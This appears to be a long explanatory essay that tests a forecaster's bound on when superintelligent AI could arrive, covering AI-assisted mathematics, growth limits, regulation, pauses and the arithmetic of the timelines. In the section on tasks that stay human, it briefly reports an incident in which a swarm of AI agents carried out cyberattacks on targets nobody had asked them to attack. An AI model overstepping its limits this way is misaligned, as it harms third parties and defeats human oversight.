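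In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude together proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Many people had expected the proof to require a deep new insight. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had expected such a problem to require either an entirely new kind of mathematics or a link between previously unconnected fields. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao still thought in October, five weeks before the proof, that the problem was beyond current AI.

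As far as mathematicians can tell, the Riemann proof needed no new type of mathematics, but it connected unusually many areas. Zador, who is not a mathematician, used Claude to sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof draws on about 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps join different fields. Both figures are the highest of the five.

It is hard to say how much of the invention was Claude's. Alpöge says that he had a plan to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and that he found the right setting for the full problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Nobody yet understands the whole proof, which would fill about 60,000 pages (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).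 Mathematicians may still find an important new concept in it, or find that most of it is unnecessary.

In other results, AI has produced more modest new ideas. In August an unreleased version of Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the Riemann hypothesis predicts, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that Claude first tried 650 ideas that failed, with 60 other copies checking them. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. Physics World describes an AI solution, less than a page long, to a problem of Paul Erdős that people had worked on for 60 years. The model did not use the approach from probability theory that everyone else had started from.

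None of these results founded a new field. Before the Riemann proof, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics" (reported by The Algorithmic Bridge). In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) writes that AI succeeds in mathematics because people spent centuries turning scattered results into clear general theories, which became its training data. Tao considers building such theories the slowest stage of mathematics and the one least suited to AI. A long chain of inventions depends on this kind of work, because others must be able to build easily on each new step.

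How encouraging the proofs are for AI research depends on what kind of idea is missing. The transformer combined attention, residual connections and other existing parts. If continual learning also needs only the right combination of known parts, AI that can search every field at once may find it soon. The proofs are much weaker evidence about whether AI could invent a wholly new concept.

*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, objects that a real proof has to give people understanding. This hardly affects the bound, since a developer could use a training method that works even if nobody knew why. A more important difference is that a computer can confirm a formal proof with near certainty, whereas a developer can trust a continual-learning method only after a large model still works after many updates. Mathematics therefore gives a reason to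 expect an earlier breakthrough, but little evidence about *k* in research that depends on large experiments.

### Whether there is anything to find

The formula assumes that the missing idea exists. One of Nesov's readers doubts that AI can keep redesigning itself into something far more intelligent. They expect researchers to apply the lessons of biology to computer chips, build a mild superintelligence, and then run into diminishing returns. That AI would look for another major improvement and fail to find one, or even prove that there is none. If there is none, *N* would be infinite and no amount of compute would produce the stronger kind of superintelligence.

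Nesov replies that strong continual learning would be enough to start the process. An AI that could build on its own inventions straight away would soon discover more efficient designs, which would get more intelligence out of the same chips.

Nesov's reply assumes that better designs exist, which is the point in dispute. But the upper bound requires a weaker assumption. Human brains learn continually and from few examples, so a physical system can do both. Even without a design fundamentally better than the brain's, an AI that learned as well as a person, thought a hundred times faster and ran as millions of cooperating copies would have a good chance of outperforming tens of thousands of experts, the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for ASI. The reader's objection therefore casts more doubt on how far AI could exceed that standard than on the date by which AI could reach it.

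## Checking what could stop or slow the build-out

Nesov's bound assumes that no ban, pause, war or comparable disruption occurs. Such a condition can make a forecast impossible to refute, because the forecaster can call any delay a disruption. To be fair, the forecast should define the condition in advance, and the condition should cover only events that stop the build-out altogether. The dates have to allow for slow adoption, ordinary regulation and local opposition, because new technologies always meet these.

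Even on this narrow reading, the condition rules out a lot. Nobody knows the yearly chance of such an event, but even a small one adds up over 24 years. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one event by 2050 would be 21%, and at 3% a year it would be 52%.

### Tasks that stay human

Automation frees workers for the tasks that AI can't do. If workers are spread evenly across 20 equally large tasks, and AI takes over 19 of them, everybody can move to the last task. It then has 20 times as many workers as before, so output can grow 20-fold before people become scarce again. Binder uses this example to argue that a few hard-to-automate tasks wouldn't prevent very fast growth, and expects that people would probably have automated them by the time the economy had grown that much.

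But a 20-fold increase is only 4.3 doublings, and Nesov needs ten, which is about a thousandfold. If humans still do a share *f* of tasks, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/*f*, so a thousandfold increase requires AI to do all but one task in a thousand.

This rule is strict because it assumes that no task can replace another. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of nine objections to the idea that AI could make the economy grow ten times faster, allow for some replacement. If automated work becomes practically unlimited, their formula amounts to

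growth factor = (1/*f*)<sup>1/(1 − *σ*)</sup>

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily plentiful work can replace scarce work. When *σ* is zero, no replacement is possible and the formula reduces to Binder's rule. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for replacing labour with capital in the American economy.

| Share of tasks that stay human | Maximum growth if *σ* = 0 | If *σ* = 1/3 | If *σ* = 1/2 |
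|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold | 89-fold | 400-fold |
| 1% | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 32,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

For an upper bound on compute, the column for *σ* = 0 is the safest guide, since no amount of extra steel can replace a missing mirror in an EUV machine. Some of these jobs also take years to learn, so moving workers into them may not help quickly. But most human services, such as babysitting, don't matter here because chip factories don't depend on them. The economy might also need to grow only about a hundredfold if AI took a much larger share of its electricity, and then humans could still do one task in a hundred.

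Suppose people still had to do one task in 20 and compute stopped growing at 20 times its 2039 level. A breakthrough that needed 300 years of research at the original pace would take about 18 years instead of eight, even if research sped up in proportion to compute. It would arrive around 2057.

The delay should end once AI learns the remaining tasks, but that might take a long time. Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible transition, from AI's first noticeable effect on the economy to full automation, would last 30 to 40 years. That could push the bound into the 2060s. They consider such a slow transition unlikely, partly because the last tasks are the most valuable to automate, since they are the only bottleneck left once everything else is cheap.

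People may also keep tasks that AI could do, because they don't trust it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He also reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry. A company would hesitate to let such agents run a chip factory unsupervised. If people insisted on doing a quarter of all tasks themselves, output could grow only 4-fold to 16-fold until they trusted AI with more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu think such problems are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but concede they can't rule it out.

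### Adoption, demand and saving

Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That is reasonable in an argument about whether an industrial explosion will happen at all, but each year of delay matters for an upper bound that names a date.

The bound doesn't require everybody to adopt robots. If the owners of nine-tenths of industry refused, the remaining tenth would need 3.3 extra doublings to reach the same size, which would take 3.3 years at one doubling a year, or five years at 18 months per doubling. There is also some evidence that adoption will be quick. Binder notes that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, and a speaker on an Epoch AI podcast called its spread "extraordinarily fast". But anyone with a phone can start using a chatbot immediately, whereas robots need factories, wiring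 and safety approval. Slow adoption could add several years, though the seven years allowed for converting industry already cover part of that delay.

Demand is a smaller problem. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Suppose people wanted no more than that, and the economy stopped growing at ten times its present size. If AI used 30% of the electricity, and the largest training system used a tenth of AI's share, that system would have about a terawatt, a hundred times the power Nesov projects for 2031. If research kept pace with compute, the 300-year breakthrough would then arrive only about six months later than with unlimited growth. The demand that matters most is for chips, from AI companies or governments.

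People may also prefer to get some services from other people. Erdil and Besiroglu cite chess, where computers play better than any human but audiences still pay to watch humans. They think people might have this preference for 5–10% of today's tasks. Such preferences could hold down measured economic growth, but they needn't affect chip production. In another Epoch AI podcast, the economist Phil Trammell says that real GDP "is not a quantity". For Nesov's purposes, it is better to count chips and gigawatts.

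Consumption would delay the bound more. Binder calculates that if people consumed half of what the automated economy produced, output would double every 20 months. Ten doublings would then take almost 17 years instead of ten years.

Erdil and Besiroglu ask what share of output people would have to save for the economy to grow 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth. In their model, the share saved *s* has to satisfy

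cost of an AI worker per year ≤ $150,000 × *s*<sup>10/7</sup>

Erdil and Besiroglu use 2023 chip prices and an estimate of the human brain's computing power to put the cost of matching one brain at about $15,000 a year. Saving 20% of output would then be enough to fund the build-out, in line with past saving in Western countries. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to save everything. Cheaper chips would solve this problem in time, as they expect prices to halve about every two and a half years, which would cut the cost tenfold in a little over eight years.

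But an economy growing 30% a year doubles only every 2.6 years. Ten doublings would take about 26 years, so a build-out that started in 2039 would finish in about 2065. An industrial explosion could therefore meet Erdil and Besiroglu's definition and still finish about 15 years after Nesov's date.

### The odds economists give

Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of the nine objections "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to block explosive growth, yet they put the chance of explosive growth this century, given AGI this century, at only about even. Many small doubts can add up to a large one. If five objections each had a 10% chance of being right, four each had a 3% chance, and all were independent, there would be a 52% chance that none was right. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are correlated, which makes it less likely that at least one succeeds, but they also warn against extrapolating economic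 models so far beyond past experience.

Even odds by 2100 are hard to reconcile with near certainty by 2050. Part of the gap comes from regulation, which Nesov's condition partly excludes. Slow growth would also weaken the bound less than it would weaken a forecast of explosive growth, because human industry might raise compute a thousandfold by the 2050s without robots. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how reliably automation leads to fast growth.

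Some economists expect much less from AI. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would add about 1% to American GDP over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. If so, the estimate doesn't apply to an economy with useful general robots.

In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy raises a doubt that better AI wouldn't remove. He points out that economists simplify their models in ways that are harmless under ordinary conditions, but the further they take a model from those conditions, the more likely it is that one of the simplifications matters. Besiroglu replies that growth has accelerated before and is much faster today than before the industrial revolution. That is good evidence that growth can accelerate, but earlier accelerations took generations, and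 Nesov's would take about a decade.

### Slowing AI research on purpose

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the automation of AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, because those tools don't yet exist. The letter doesn't ask for a pause and delays nothing by itself, but such an effort could make a delay of years possible.

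Amodei (2026) has since outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators employee-like access. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is starting with a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

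A single six-week postponement hardly affects a date in 2050, but a wait in every model-building cycle could delay it a great deal. Suppose a cycle takes two months and the developer makes no progress during the wait. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about a quarter, and a wait of 60 to 90 days makes it four to five months long. With these longer cycles, the 12 to 18 cycles that fit into Nesov's two to three years for making robots useful would take between four and seven and a half years.

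The same rule would matter much more in the 2040s. A compulsory two-week wait would allow at most 26 cycles a year, however much the extra compute shortened the rest of the cycle. With that limit, the 300-year breakthrough would not arrive until about 2110 if automated industry matched human industry in 2039. A rule that adds months of delay today could therefore invalidate the bound if governments never relaxed it. They might not relax it, since Amodei has said that Anthropic's wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

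These figures are a worst case, because developers could keep working with older models while they waited. Amodei also doesn't want a lasting halt. In the November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and in the September one he hopes slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two". If governments adopted his plan as he intends, it would probably delay the bound by about a year or two.

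### Votes, summits and war

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Voters worried about electricity bills, land use and local control, according to Betz (*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, 2026).

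A local ban mostly moves a project to another town, so it should delay that project by months. It should delay the total build-out even less while chips are scarcer than sites, because companies can install the same chips elsewhere. State or national bans would be more serious. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had called for a moratorium until the state legislature could pass restrictions. If many large states imposed moratoriums, they could delay the build-out by a year or two while companies moved abroad.

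Opposition might grow with the build-out, because people who object to one data centre outside their town are unlikely to easily accept construction on a much larger scale. The solar panels in Binder's design for a much larger economy would cover 5–6% of the world's land. That is at least five times the area of cities and other built-up land, which Erdil and Besiroglu put at about 1.5 million square kilometres.

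American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss AI but have not agreed to slow it down. In September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After their November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. None of the announced agreements limits training runs, robots or chip factories, so they don't delay Nesov's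 chain, though the two governments could use the new talks to negotiate a limit that would.

A war over Taiwan could do more damage than any of these measures, because it would threaten TSMC's factories. If it destroyed half of the roughly 700 EUV machines that Dylan Patel expects to be in use by 2030, ASML would need more than three years to replace them at 110 machines a year. Chipmakers would also need two to three years to build new factories, partly during the same period. The total delay would be about four or five years if ASML and its suppliers were unharmed, and much longer if they weren't. War could also speed up other steps, since governments at war have often expanded production very quickly.

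### Whether competition would defeat a lasting pause

Binder thinks governments will delay an industrial explosion but find it very hard to prevent one. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state, which would collect the profits. If the United States gave up the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both gave it up, they would have to stop every other country from acquiring the robots and AI. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, so countries would always be tempted to defect, and Binder expects that someone would.

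The lead could also decide who has military power. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why an economy twice the size of its rival's might gain the equivalent of a 30-year technological advantage. They also consider whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race.

Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its new industrial technology to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power, because AI promises great wealth and military strength. Arms control has been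 imperfect and hasn't stopped proliferation.

They think governments could enforce a limit on training runs above about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOPs for some time, but not forever, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed. They cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency in computer vision doubles every 9 to 16 months. After ten years at those rates, a developer could match a banned run with between 180 and 10,000 times less compute. This estimate overstates the problem if researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, because the limit would also slow that research.

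The strongest reason to doubt the competition argument is that so few companies can supply advanced chips. Binder writes that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere", which is more plausible for steelworks and solar panels than for EUV machines. Chipmakers depend on ASML for these machines, so a few governments could stop the growth of compute. The American export limits show that at least one government is willing to use its power over chips. No country could hide a thousandfold increase, which would take roughly 175,000 EUV machines and many terawatts of electricity.

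Verifying what a laboratory does with the chips it already has is harder. An inspector outside the company can count machines but can't tell whether it is using its latest model to design the next one. Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work alongside bank employees. He admits that verifying compliance in authoritarian countries would be a serious challenge. A treaty that limited new chip factories would be easier to check than one that limited research, and would be enough to break the last step of Nesov's chain.

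Amodei also thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions because it is ahead of China and has other ways to slow China down. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This is a good case for slowing down by months or a few years while the lead lasts, but an indefinite pause would need China's consent.

The history of restraint is also less discouraging for a pause than Erdil and Besiroglu suggest. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons eight decades after the first test, so imperfect arms control can slow the spread of a valuable technology for a long time. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to hold growth near its historical rate for several decades, but breaking Nesov's bound would be much easier than that. A 15-year pause would move the bound from 2050 to 2065, even if every country abandoned the pause afterwards.

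If Chinese companies are mass-producing EUV machines by 2035–2037, governments will no longer be able to stop the growth of compute by controlling ASML and its suppliers. A pause agreed before then could plausibly last a decade or more. By 2040, several countries might have automated industries that were already doubling, and a pause would require each country to trust the others to stop.

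## Adding up the dates and testing the total

Nesov's dates come from adding up how long each step takes, so the total is easy to check. The last column of the table replaces three of Nesov's figures with more cautious ones: AI runs its own development by 2035, industry takes seven years to convert, and each doubling takes 18 months.

| Step | Time it takes | Nesov's dates | Exact sums | Cautious late date |
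|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs its own development | – | 2028–2032 | 2028–2032 | 2035 |
| Robots become useful for almost all physical work | 2–3 years | 2030–2034 | 2030–2035 | 2038 |
| Automated industry matches human industry | 3–5 years | 2034–2039 | 2033–2040 | 2045 |
| Compute grows a thousandfold | 10 years | 2044–2050 | 2043–2050 | 2060 |

Nesov's arithmetic is right to within a year at every step. The late dates add up to exactly 2050, and the cautious dates add up to 2060.

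### What Nesov claims for 2045, 2050 and 2060

In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, Nesov expects the breakthrough probably by 2040–2045 and certainly by 2050. In the comments, Nesov calls 2050 "extremely likely" instead of certain, and gives 2060 as the latest date if there is no ban or other disruption. The 2060 date is a looser bound with ten years of margin, and doesn't replace 2050.

The dates in the post correspond to different assumptions about how hard the breakthrough is. The range 2040–2045 is six years after automated industry matches human industry. If compute doubles every year and research speeds up in proportion, those six years produce about 90 years' worth of research at the original pace, and ten years produce almost 1,500. So "probably" covers a breakthrough that would take most of a century at the original pace, and "certainly" covers one that would take more than a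 millennium.

Nesov dates a tenfold speed-up in research to 2038–2043 and a hundredfold speed-up to 2042–2047, which implies slightly slower growth. A tenfold gain every four years is a doubling every 1.2 years, which would put the thousandfold speed-up at 2046–2051.

### Changing the growth rate

If output grows continuously at a rate *g* per year, a thousandfold increase takes

ln 1,000 / *g* ≈ 6.9 / *g* years

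The next table applies this to growth rates from Binder's series, starting from Nesov's range of 2034–2039. The two fastest rates are the ends of the central estimate's range in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, where industry adopts methods suited to cheap robot labour. Except for the two round doubling times, the other rates come from *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

| Growth rate per year | Assumption | Years for a thousandfold increase | End date |
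|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Better methods, upper end | 3.5 | 2037–2042 |
| 1 | Better methods, lower end | 6.9 | 2041–2046 |
| 0.79 | Today's methods, equipment running day and night | 8.7 | 2043–2048 |
| 0.69 | Nesov's doubling every year | 10 | 2044–2049 |
| 0.59 | Day and night, with construction delays and costlier mining | 11.7 | 2046–2051 |
| 0.56 | Equipment running for today's hours | 12.3 | 2046–2051 |
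| 0.35 | A doubling every two years | 20 | 2054–2059 |
| 0.32 | As for 0.59, with people consuming much of the output | 21.6 | 2056–2061 |

The doubling time affects the total more than any other duration because the total includes it ten times. Adding a month to each doubling delays the final date by ten months, while adding a month to an earlier step delays it by one.

Better methods also can't cancel out construction delays. Binder illustrates this with an economy that has only one industry. If it would grow at a rate *a* without delays, and new equipment starts working *L* years after the industry makes it, then

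*g* = *a* × e<sup>−*gL*</sup>

A one-year delay lowers a growth rate of 0.79 to 0.49 and a growth rate of 2 to 0.85. The thousandfold increase then takes about 14 years instead of 8.7 in the slower economy, and about eight instead of 3.5 in the faster one, so the delay adds roughly five years in both cases.

### Adding a late start, a slow conversion and weaker returns

Weak investment would lengthen the conversion only modestly. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* presents a simple calculation in which the existing economy invests a fixed share of its output each year in an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If the share is 13%, about what the United States now invests in buildings, equipment and housing, total output doubles in about five years. If the share is 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve years. The smaller share is 130 times less money, but the automated sector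 makes up that difference by doubling seven times, so very cautious investors could delay the bound by about seven years.

The returns to compute are harder to estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. In this model, a thousandfold increase in compute alone makes research about 32 times as fast, while a thousandfold increase in both compute and labour makes it a thousand times as fast.

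More compute can provide both, since AI researchers run on chips too. But Cotra's labour figure is for researchers who do everything faster, whereas extra chips mostly provide more copies of an AI. She points out that a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person. The true return therefore probably lies between her two cases. If research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power *k*, those cases correspond to *k* = 0.5 and *k* = 1.

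The next table starts from the exact late sums, in which automated industry matches human industry in 2040. It shows when compute reaches a thousandfold increase and when a breakthrough arrives that needs 300 years of research at the original pace.

| Change | Thousandfold compute | Breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2050 | 2048 |
| AI runs its own development in 2035 instead of 2032 | 2053 | 2051 |
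| Conversion takes seven years instead of five | 2052 | 2050 |
| Each doubling takes 18 months | 2055 | 2051 |
| Each doubling takes two years | 2060 | 2053 |
| *k* is 0.5 | 2050 | 2053 |
| Late start, long conversion and 18-month doublings | 2060 | 2056 |
| The same, with *k* at 0.5 | 2060 | 2063 |
| The same, with two-year doublings | 2065 | 2068 |

Each of the five changes, made alone, moves the breakthrough to between 2050 and 2053. Nesov's 2050 bound therefore has almost no margin for error, while the 2060 bound holds under any one of these changes and most combinations of them. The 2060 bound fails if doublings are slow, returns are weak, the start is late and the conversion is long.

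### Turning the sum into a probability

The chain has five premises:

1. AI takes over its own development on time.
2. It makes robots useful.
3. Industry converts.
4. Industry and chip output then double fast enough.
5. The extra compute speeds up research enough to find the missing idea.

Suppose each premise has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent. The chance that all five are true is

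0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 77%

The chain isn't the only way to get ASI by the date, because somebody may find the breakthrough earlier. Nesov gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032. If *q* is the chance that the chain works when no early breakthrough has happened, the total is

0.5 + 0.5 × *q* = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.77 ≈ 89%

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the 95%, and small changes to it matter.

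| Assumptions | Total |
|---|---|
| Each premise 95% likely | 89% |
| Each premise 90% likely | 80% |
| Each premise 80% likely | 66% |
| 95%, with a further 30% chance that people find the breakthrough after 2032 without the chain | 92% |
| 95%, with a 1% chance each year from 2032 to 2050 of a disruption that stops the chain | 82% |
| 95%, with a 3% chance each year | 72% |

Each premise also needs a deadline before anyone can give it a probability. A 95% probability is much easier to defend for steps that lead to 2060 than for steps that lead to 2050.

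The premises aren't independent either. If AI is good enough to run its own development by 2030, it is more likely to make robots useful by 2034, and useful robots make investors more likely to pay to convert industry. When premises tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that all of them hold is higher than the product of their probabilities. With five premises at 95%, that chance can range from 75%, if no two ever fail together, to 95%, if all five always fail together.

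*Multiple stage fallacy* describes how people go wrong when they multiply such probabilities. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he would have to pass six stages with at most a 50% chance at each. By late March Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance. Silver should have asked how likely Trump was to pass the fifth stage given that he had already passed four. People also tend to choose middling probabilities for each stage and to overlook other routes to the same result, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

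Dependence can also lower the total. If 2032 passes without a breakthrough, AI has probably turned out harder than many people expected, and the same difficulty could hold back automated engineering. The chain would then have to work in the circumstances least favourable to it. If *q* is 60% in those circumstances, the total falls to 80%.

A forecaster can respond by adding more routes. For example, if the robots fail, human industry might still repeat this decade's growth in training compute by about 2050, as Nesov estimated in *Slowdown After 2028*. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that slightly overestimating each of many routes can make almost anything look certain. Four independent routes with a 50% chance each would give 94%, but if all four depended on the same missing idea, the chance could be as low as 50%. Human industry is only partly a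 separate route, because it doesn't need robots but still depends on extra compute speeding up research.

A recent surprise is a reason to distrust very confident models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that METR's findings at Anthropic imply that AI is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November 2026. Faster progress than forecast doesn't threaten an upper bound, but a model that can underestimate progress this badly can also overestimate it.

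### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to read the upper bound as a median. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Someone could accept these forecasts and still consider 2060 a sound upper bound. Anyone deciding when to prepare would make a serious error by treating 2050 as the expected date.

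Adding up every worst case makes the opposite error. Suppose four delays are independent, roughly bell-shaped, and each has a 5% chance of running at least five years over its typical length. The chance that all four run over by that much is one in 160,000. The total has a 5% chance of running over by at least about ten years, not twenty, because independent errors partly cancel. Real delays have common causes, such as a financial crash, so the right allowance lies between ten and twenty years. The 2068 date in the last row of the sensitivity table is therefore much more pessimistic than any single assumption behind it.

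Adding up the dates can also count a delay twice. The four to five years in which electricity output first doubles in Binder's model are the same years as Nesov's three to five years of conversion, so adding the two figures would make the bound about four years too late. The growth rate of 0.59 already includes construction delays, so adding those separately would count them twice as well.

But a forecaster who counts the conversion only once can still leave out the time robot industry takes to reach full speed after it matches human industry. With half of output reinvested and a half-year construction delay, Binder's second doubling takes another 2.3 years. Nesov's ten years don't include this time to reach full speed, and including it would add a year or so.

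Finally, estimates such as Binder's maximum growth rates and Nesov's 2050 cover only what is technically feasible. To predict when people will build ASI, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely owners, voters and governments are to go ahead.

### Signs that would move the date

The clearest sign for the first step would be AI that can design useful evaluations. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff had not yet seen this as of November. Success at this would be stronger evidence than another doubling of the time horizon, because a lack of judgement is the most likely reason for missing 2032.

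A second sign is the pace of progress inside the laboratories. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already reached it. But much of the evidence behind METR's estimate is secret, and METR reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret it. Similar findings at a second company, with more of the evidence public, would make an early start much more credible.

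Simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. If mid-2028 passes without one, those extrapolations will have failed, although Nesov's range will have only just begun. Naam found that AI's time horizon on real work is far shorter than benchmarks imply. If that gap keeps widening, a later date will become more likely.

Companies' own targets are also worth following. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months, developments that AI company leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, OpenAI's automated researcher, targeted for March 2028, would arrive between that date and late 2030.

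The best signs for robots are how reliably they work in unfamiliar places and what buyers use them for. Useful robots by 2034 would be unlikely if robots in 2032 still failed almost half the time in unfamiliar homes, as Figure's did in 2026, and factories and warehouses still received less than a fifth of humanoid shipments.

The conversion of industry should show up first in the production of parts and machines. Denain and Rivière expect makers of precision gearboxes to at least double their output by 2028, on the way to quadrupling it by 2030. Slower growth would suggest that the conversion will take longer. In Binder's model, machinery and metals expand first, so an industrial explosion would appear in ordinary industrial statistics well before it affected total electricity output. More than 20 million robots are at work in the model by about the fourth year.

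After that, the main thing to track is the doubling time. According to Forethought, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while Nesov's timeline requires automated industry to double every year. Chip output should be tracked separately because it could fall behind without slowing the rest of the economy. ASML plans to raise its yearly output of EUV machines by about 30%, but chip output would have to grow by about 60% a year to double every 18 months. If chip output still took three years to double in the early 2040s, the thousandfold increase would slip into the 2070s, even if robots and power stations multiplied on schedule.

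Evidence about the last step could arrive much sooner. Laboratories' compute should grow more than a hundredfold between 2026 and 2031, enough to show whether training runs get shorter and research gets faster as laboratories add chips. If ten times as much compute made research ten times as fast, *k* would be close to 1. If it made research only about three times as fast, *k* would be about 0.5, and a 300-year breakthrough would take almost six years longer than at *k* = 1, even with compute doubling every year.

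## Comparing the result with other ways to bound the date

Since the 1980s, forecasters have tried to estimate when human-level AI will arrive without predicting how anybody will invent it. Most started from biology, reasoning that nature has already produced one general intelligence, so the computation it used might show how much people will need.

### Repeating evolution on a computer

Evolution produced the human mind by trial and error, without any theory of intelligence. People who could afford as much computation as that search took should be able to find an intelligent design too, even with very crude methods. Ajeya Cotra estimated the amount in a 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and called it the evolution anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list the three rough numbers that she multiplied:

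- The first neurons appeared about a billion years ago, or roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds.
- About 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at any one time.
- The average animal's neurons did about 10<sup>4</sup> operations per second, as many as those of a nematode, a tiny worm.

10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>21</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOPs

The training run that Nesov expects in 2031 would use 2.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOPs. The number of doublings between the two is

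log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>41</sup> / (2.2 × 10<sup>29</sup>)) ≈ 39

Nesov needs only ten doublings of compute. If compute doubled every year once automated industry matched human industry, 39 doublings would take until 2073–2078. That much compute also wouldn't fit on Earth without far more efficient chips or algorithms. At the efficiency Nesov expects in 2031, a run of the same length would draw 4.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> watts, about 26,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

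Nesov's bound is so much earlier because the search starts from AI that already has most human knowledge. Extra compute only has to speed up that AI's research. But Nesov has to assume that this research can find the missing idea, whereas repeating evolution requires no insight.

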